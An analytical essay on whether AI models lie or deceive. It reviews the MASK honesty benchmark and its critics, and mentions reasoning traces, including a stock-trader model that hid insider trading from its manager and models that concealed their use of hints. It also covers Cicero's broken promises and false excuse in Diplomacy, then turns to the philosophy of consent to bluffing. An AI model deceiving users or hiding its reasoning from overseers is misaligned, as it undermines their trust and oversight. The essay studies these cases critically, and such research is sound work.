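*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model says what it believes by comparing its answers with and without a reason to lie. In each of 1,500 examples, a "pressure prompt" puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful, such as writing publicity for a company with something to hide. Separately, the researchers ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief and count an answer under pressure as a lie if it contradicts them. They don't count evasions as lies, or any answer in cases where the neutral answers are inconsistent.

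Ren and colleagues list lying rates for ten models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, in 26.6 per cent of examples, GPT-4o lied in 44.5 per cent, and Grok 2 lied most, in 63.0 per cent. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60), which shows that the test measures something other than knowledge.

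The test is good evidence that a model able to supply the right answer can still give a different one, but it is weaker evidence of intent. Ren and colleagues define lying as requiring an intention to make someone believe the statement, but they built that intention into the scenarios instead of checking for it. According to Scale Labs, part of the company that helped to create the benchmark, 15 to 25 per cent of the prompts in most categories, and about half of those about disinformation, directly request the falsehood. A model that complies may only be following instructions.

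Smith and colleagues argue that many of the scenarios also invite role play. In one, the model is a secret agent guarding classified documents after a security breach, and the president asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered as if writing a novel, describing its rigid posture and steady voice before assuring the president that the documents were secure. This is a lie under the benchmark's rules. Most of the models they questioned rated such prompts as much less likely to occur in real use than prompts from actual applications. When told that it could stop role-playing, Gemini almost always dropped the character.

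A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen even when questioned. They think it had probably come to believe this, in which case its claim was a mistake rather than a lie. Asking Gemini a neutral question in a different context would not have revealed such a change.

Ren and colleagues checked their results by asking GPT-4o afterwards, outside its assigned character, whether it had lied. Its answers agreed with the benchmark's verdict in 83.6 per cent of cases. But actors can also say after a performance which of their lines were false, so the check does not distinguish lying from role play.

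According to Smith and colleagues, a deceiver in the full sense acts because of the effect the act will have on someone else's mind. They contrast a bluffing poker player with a dog that has learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden. The player would act differently if they believed something different about their opponent, while the dog may keep whining even if its owner is plainly sceptical. So we can test a language model by changing what its listener knows and seeing whether the model changes its story.

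Smith and colleagues note that a chatbot's beliefs are hard to infer because its goals are uncertain too, and because it only talks in conversation, so there are no actions to compare with its words. Testing a model in a game helps with both problems, since the game gives it a goal and moves to make. If a model playing the killer claimed to have been elsewhere when nobody had seen the murder, but claimed self-defence when somebody had, its denials would be harder to dismiss as a habit.

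The reasoning that many models write out before answering offers more direct evidence. In one experiment, a model playing a stock trader acted on an inside tip and sometimes wrote that it could not admit this to its manager. But written reasoning is not a complete record of what determines an answer. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which hints often changed models' answers, but the models acknowledged using the hints in their written reasoning only 20 to 30 per cent of the time.

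Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on scheming by AI systems with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Herbert Terrace, who was raising another chimpanzee, Nim, at first shared the excitement about apes learning language. But when he recorded and counted Nim's signs, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting them. Nim may only have learned that enough signing brought food or tickles.

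Summerfield and colleagues see similar mistakes in studies that rely on striking anecdotes, lack control conditions and describe models in mental terms without good reason. They accept that AI systems might scheme, and they want better experiments because the risk is serious. They also separate what a system can do from what it tends to do. A model that lies after the rules have made it the killer shows that it can lie convincingly. Games like Diplomacy can test whether it tends to lie, because a player can keep its promises and still win.

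## If players agree to be bluffed, is anyone deceived?

Everyone who joins a game of *Hoodwinked* agrees to play with a liar, and everyone who sits down to poker expects bluffs. Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh raised this point against Park and colleagues in the Science Media Centre comments. He wrote that bluffing is as common in poker as backstabbing is in *Diplomacy*. He argued that what matters is that players know others might deceive them, and that people who play against an AI "should know that it can deceive them, too".

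The players' agreement could excuse a bluffing program in several ways. It may mean that the program deceives players without wronging them, that its false statements are not lies because players had fair warning, or that players expect bluffs, discount them, and so never form a false belief. Only the last claim would show that the program deceives nobody. Rovatsos's wording does not imply that claim, since a program can still deceive people who know that it might.

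### Deceived but not wronged

McBain (2003), in *The Moral Poker Face*, treats bluffing as a type of deception that poker permits and sometimes requires. The paper responds to László Mérő, who had used game theory and Kantian ethics to argue that people may also bluff in everyday life. McBain replies that a bluff in poker is still deception but is permissible because the players know bluffing is part of the game, whereas people in everyday situations have no such knowledge.

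The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius gave consent a larger role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that a lie must violate the listener's right to judge freely, so nobody can lie to people who have given up that right by agreeing to hear untruths. He even allowed presumed consent, as when someone comforts a sick friend with a falsehood. But the friend still ends up believing something false, and so is deceived even if, by Grotius's definition, nobody has lied. Critics object that such definitions excuse conduct merely by renaming it.

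### Does fair warning prevent a lie?

The psychologist Aldert Vrij, whom the encyclopedia also quotes, defines a lie as a deliberate attempt "without forewarning" to create a belief that the communicator considers untrue. His definition does not require a statement, so a bet on a weak hand would be a lie if the rules of poker did not warn everyone to expect such bets. Under definitions that require a statement, a bet is never a lie, and the warning matters only for what players say, as in Diplomacy.

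Fallis (2009) argues in *What is Lying?* that people lie when they say something they believe to be false while believing that the ordinary norm against doing so is in force. An actor who claims on stage to be the Prince of Denmark is not lying, because the norm does not apply to a performance. A wink can also suspend it. For Fallis, the norm is in force where people usually follow it, expect others to follow it, and think it reasonable to rebuke anyone who doesn't.

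By that test, the norm seems to apply in Diplomacy. Players tell the truth most of the time, and the human player demanded an explanation when Cicero broke its agreement with Russia. Players may break their promises because the rules make agreements non-binding, but this rule does not signal that a particular promise should be disregarded, the way a wink would.

Thomas Carson's definition of lying is more favourable to the players. Carson thinks that people lie only if they guarantee the truth of what they say. In his example, two negotiators routinely misstate their best price. Each knows that the other does this, so neither guarantees anything, and neither lies. Experienced Diplomacy players might say the same of their promises. But Fallis describes a witness who gives a gangster a false alibi, then adds that he is bad with dates. The witness has withdrawn any guarantee, yet he still seems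 to have lied. Fallis later revised his own definition, and in one version a liar only has to intend to communicate something false. A Diplomacy player who promises support while planning an attack has that intention, even if the rules allow broken promises.

A lie also need not deceive anyone. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* discusses a dealer who asserts something they do not believe. It calls this a lie, but not an unethical one, because it duped and harmed nobody. Whether a false promise in Diplomacy is a lie therefore does not settle whether it deceives anyone.

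### A bluff against someone who expects it

Kuhn poker, a game small enough to solve by hand, shows what a bluff does to an opponent who knows exactly how often to expect one. The deck contains only a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and take one card. The first player either bets another chip or checks, which means passing without a bet. If the first player checks, the second may bet. A player facing a bet either calls by matching it or folds and loses the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

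In one equilibrium, the first player bets with every king and a third of jacks, and checks with every queen. Suppose the second player holds the queen. The first player is then equally likely to have the king or the jack, and six such deals will go as follows on average.

| First player's card and move | Deals out of six | Queen-holder's credence in the true card |
|---|---|---|
| King, bets | 3 | 3/4 |
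| Jack, bets | 1 | 1/4 |
| Jack, checks | 2 | 1 |

Three of the four bets come from a king, so a queen-holder who sees a bet should give the king a credence of 3/4 and the jack 1/4. Because the pot holds two chips and the bet is one, calling and folding do equally well when the chance of a bluff is 1/4. Over many deals, these credences are exactly right. But when the first player bets with the jack, the queen-holder's credence in the truth, that the first player holds the jack, falls from 1/2 to 1/4. A check would have raised it to 1.

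*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines deception in a way that covers this case. A message is deceptive if the sender could have sent another one that would have left the receiver closer to the truth. More exactly, the beliefs it produces must be a mixture of the beliefs the other message would have produced, which must give the truth some probability, and beliefs that give it none. In Kuhn poker, a check would have made the queen-holder certain that the bluffer held the jack. After a bluff, the queen-holder gives the jack a probability of 1/4 and the king 3/4. These beliefs mix certainty of the jack with certainty of the king, which gives the truth no probability, so the bluff is deceptive.

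Sobel defines a bluff as a deceptive move that the sender would not have made if the receiver had known the truth. For example, a player with a jack would not bet against an opponent with a queen if the opponent could see the jack. Such deception can occur even in equilibrium, between players who reason perfectly and know each other's strategies.

Sobel's definition is broad enough to cover telling only part of the truth when the sender could have told all of it, and a doctor hiding a fatal diagnosis for the patient's sake. It also covers checking with a king to conceal it, as the first player sometimes does in other equilibria of Kuhn poker. Anyone who distinguishes deception from concealment will find the definition too broad. But the bluff with the jack would count as deception under a narrower definition too, because it leaves the queen-holder further from the truth than before the first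 player moved. In Ward and colleagues' war game, the weak signaller's defence counts as deception only under the broad definition, because it leaves the target's credence unchanged and is deceptive only by comparison with a retreat.

Someone who denies that the queen-holder is deceived could reply that the queen-holder only believes there is a 3/4 chance of a king, which is true given the first player's strategy. The queen-holder knows that strategy and is not deceived about it, but has still moved further from the truth about the card.

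This reply would also excuse many ordinary lies. Fallis considers Brian Huss's proposal that bluffing differs from lying because a player can bluff someone who suspects a trick. Fallis answers that people can also lie to a suspicious listener, hoping at least to raise the listener's confidence in something false. If a statement can deceive in this way, a bet presumably can too.

Sobel accepts that some expected falsehoods deceive nobody. If everyone who writes letters of recommendation exaggerates by a predictable amount, readers can correct for it. A poker player prevents this correction by betting on both strong and weak hands. A receiver who ignores a message cannot be deceived by it either, but the queen-holder would lose by ignoring bets. Across the six deals, someone who pays attention to bets has an average credence of 3/4 in the true card, compared with 1/2 for someone who does not.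 Paying attention means being misled in one deal out of six but better informed overall. That is a good reason to accept the deception, but it does not show that there isn't any.

### The firefly's signal

The case of a predatory firefly seems to support the opposite view. Some female fireflies imitate the mating flashes of females of other species and eat the males that respond. *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!*, an online essay about signalling, describes a firefly entering an area that contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and nothing with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash, so a flash makes the visitor certain that a mate is present. When a predator begins to copy the signal, the probability the visitor assigns to a predator falls from 1/6 to 0, even though one is there.

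Now suppose the prey species adapts. If every mate and every predator flashes, a flash should leave the visitor with a credence of 2/3 in a mate and 1/3 in a predator. Even a predator's flash therefore doubles the visitor's credence in a predator. The essay quotes Don Fallis and Peter Lewis, who conclude that the predator's signal "is not actually misleading or deceptive". Sobel's definition gives the same result if the predator can only flash or stay dark, because staying dark would have convinced the visitor that nothing was there, which is even further from the truth.

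But this result depends on the third possibility, that the area is empty. The flash can raise the visitor's credence in both a mate and a predator because it rules that possibility out. The queen-holder in Kuhn poker has only two possibilities, so any credence that a bet adds to the king must come from the jack. A fully discounted bluff therefore still lowers the queen-holder's credence in the truth, unlike the predator's fully discounted flash.

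Even for fireflies, the result is doubtful. A reader of the essay objected that the flash also raises the visitor's credence in a mate from 1/3 to 2/3, and that this seems to be why the predator uses it. In a clearer example from the comments, someone is looking for an object that is equally likely to be north, east, south or west. Two thirds of witnesses give the right direction, and the rest give the opposite one. If the object is in the north and a hostile witness says "south", the searcher's credence in north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, but credence in south rises to 2/3, so the searcher goes the wrong way. It would be odd to deny that the witness deceived the searcher, and Sobel's definition counts this as deception because the witness could have said "north".

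### Do Diplomacy players see lies coming?

Outside these small games, players do not know exactly how often to expect a falsehood. In 2020, Peskov and colleagues published a collection of twelve Diplomacy games in which players labelled their own lies and recorded which messages from others they suspected. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), which uses this collection, reports that lies about moves made up fewer than 1.7 per cent of all messages, but a sample of 1,000 messages contained 80 lies of any kind. Most lies therefore seem to have been about something other than moves, and a rule like Cicero's, which tied messages to planned moves, would not have prevented them.

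If 8 per cent of messages are lies, a player with no other clue should be 92 per cent confident that each message is true. A player who allows for lying in this way will still almost fully believe every lie. Promises may be less reliable than the average message. Experts had written out the moves under negotiation for 344 messages, and 59 of those, about one in six, were lies. Even at that rate, a careful reader would usually believe a promise. An occasional lie can achieve more when people are generally honest, so players can know the rules perfectly well and still be fooled.

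Other evidence supports this conclusion. Players in Wongkamjan and colleagues' games knew that a computer was taking part but still caught few of the lies that people told them. They could not use a general warning to work out which messages to doubt.

The players' own labels are better evidence of what they intended when they wrote than of what their listeners ended up believing. Wongkamjan and colleagues describe an exchange in which Germany asked France to keep Burgundy clear. France agreed, marked the message as truthful, and then moved into Burgundy. They offer this as an example of an unreliable human label, but France may have meant the promise and changed plans later, in which case the label was right and France did not lie.

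### What the players had agreed to

Players who accept deception in a game do not accept every kind. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine describes a hand of Texas hold'em in which a player known as Mountain Mike held four twos. His opponent, The-G, bet everything on a worthless hand, and Mike called. Before either showed his cards, The-G shouted that he had four aces. Mike threw his cards away in disgust, folding the winning hand. When The-G revealed his cards, other players and staff had to hold Mike back.

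The-G had broken no formal rule. Under casino rules, the hand continues until someone folds or both players turn over their cards. But players generally understand that the bluffing ends when somebody calls the final bet, and a bluffer who gets caught often admits it. The article compares poker players to boxers, who agree to be punched during a round but not between rounds. Players' consent to being bluffed therefore depends on their shared understanding as well as the written rules. A program that learned only the formal rules would have no reason to avoid The-G's lie.

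Consent can also fail even when the rules are clear. In the article's example, a rich visitor called Tex plans to get drunk and play until he wins everyone's money or loses his own. He makes this plan while sober, but once drunk he can no longer make an informed decision to continue. The article concludes that it is wrong to keep playing against him, though it acknowledges that many professionals would disagree.

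It is harder to say whether people consent to lies in business. Negotiators who lie about the lowest price they would accept sometimes defend themselves by comparing negotiation to poker. Charles Sherwood rejected this defence in 2021. Negotiators never say that they consent to lies, so their consent would have to be unspoken. Unspoken consent can normally be put into words without changing anything. For example, a diner who orders from a menu could sign a promise to pay, and the meal would go ahead as before. But if negotiators announced that they consented to lies, Sherwood argued, their statements would lose nearly all their meaning. Some Kantian philosophers make the related argument that proper consent to a lie requires knowing the truth, and a listener who knows the truth cannot be deceived.

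Both arguments work best against consent to one particular lie. People who agree to hear ten statements, one of them false, can still be fooled because they do not know which one it is. In the parlour game *Liar, Liar*, players score points by lying successfully about their own lives, and anyone who joins has plainly agreed to that. People can therefore consent to being deceived, but this does not show that car buyers do, since they may put up with a dealer's lies only because they need a car.

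A bluff may be acceptable even without consent if the person bluffed knowingly took the risk. Suppose a man joins a poker game after announcing that nobody has his permission to lie to him. He has refused consent, but he knows how the others play, and it would be unfair to make them change the game for him. He has little ground for complaint if a bluff works. A car buyer who doesn't know that dealers misstate their prices has not knowingly taken the same risk.

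Cicero's opponents knew that other players might break their promises. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' later games, Cicero broke promises less often than people did, so its opponents probably took no greater risk of betrayal than they expected. But Meta had not told them that one of the players was a machine, so they could judge a promise only by what human players usually do. When Cicero blamed an absence on a call with its girlfriend, it misled them about something they had no reason to think was part of the game. Rovatsos's defence does not cover this, because it assumes that people know they are playing against an AI. Rovatsos also wanted the law to require that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, whether or not it might deceive them.
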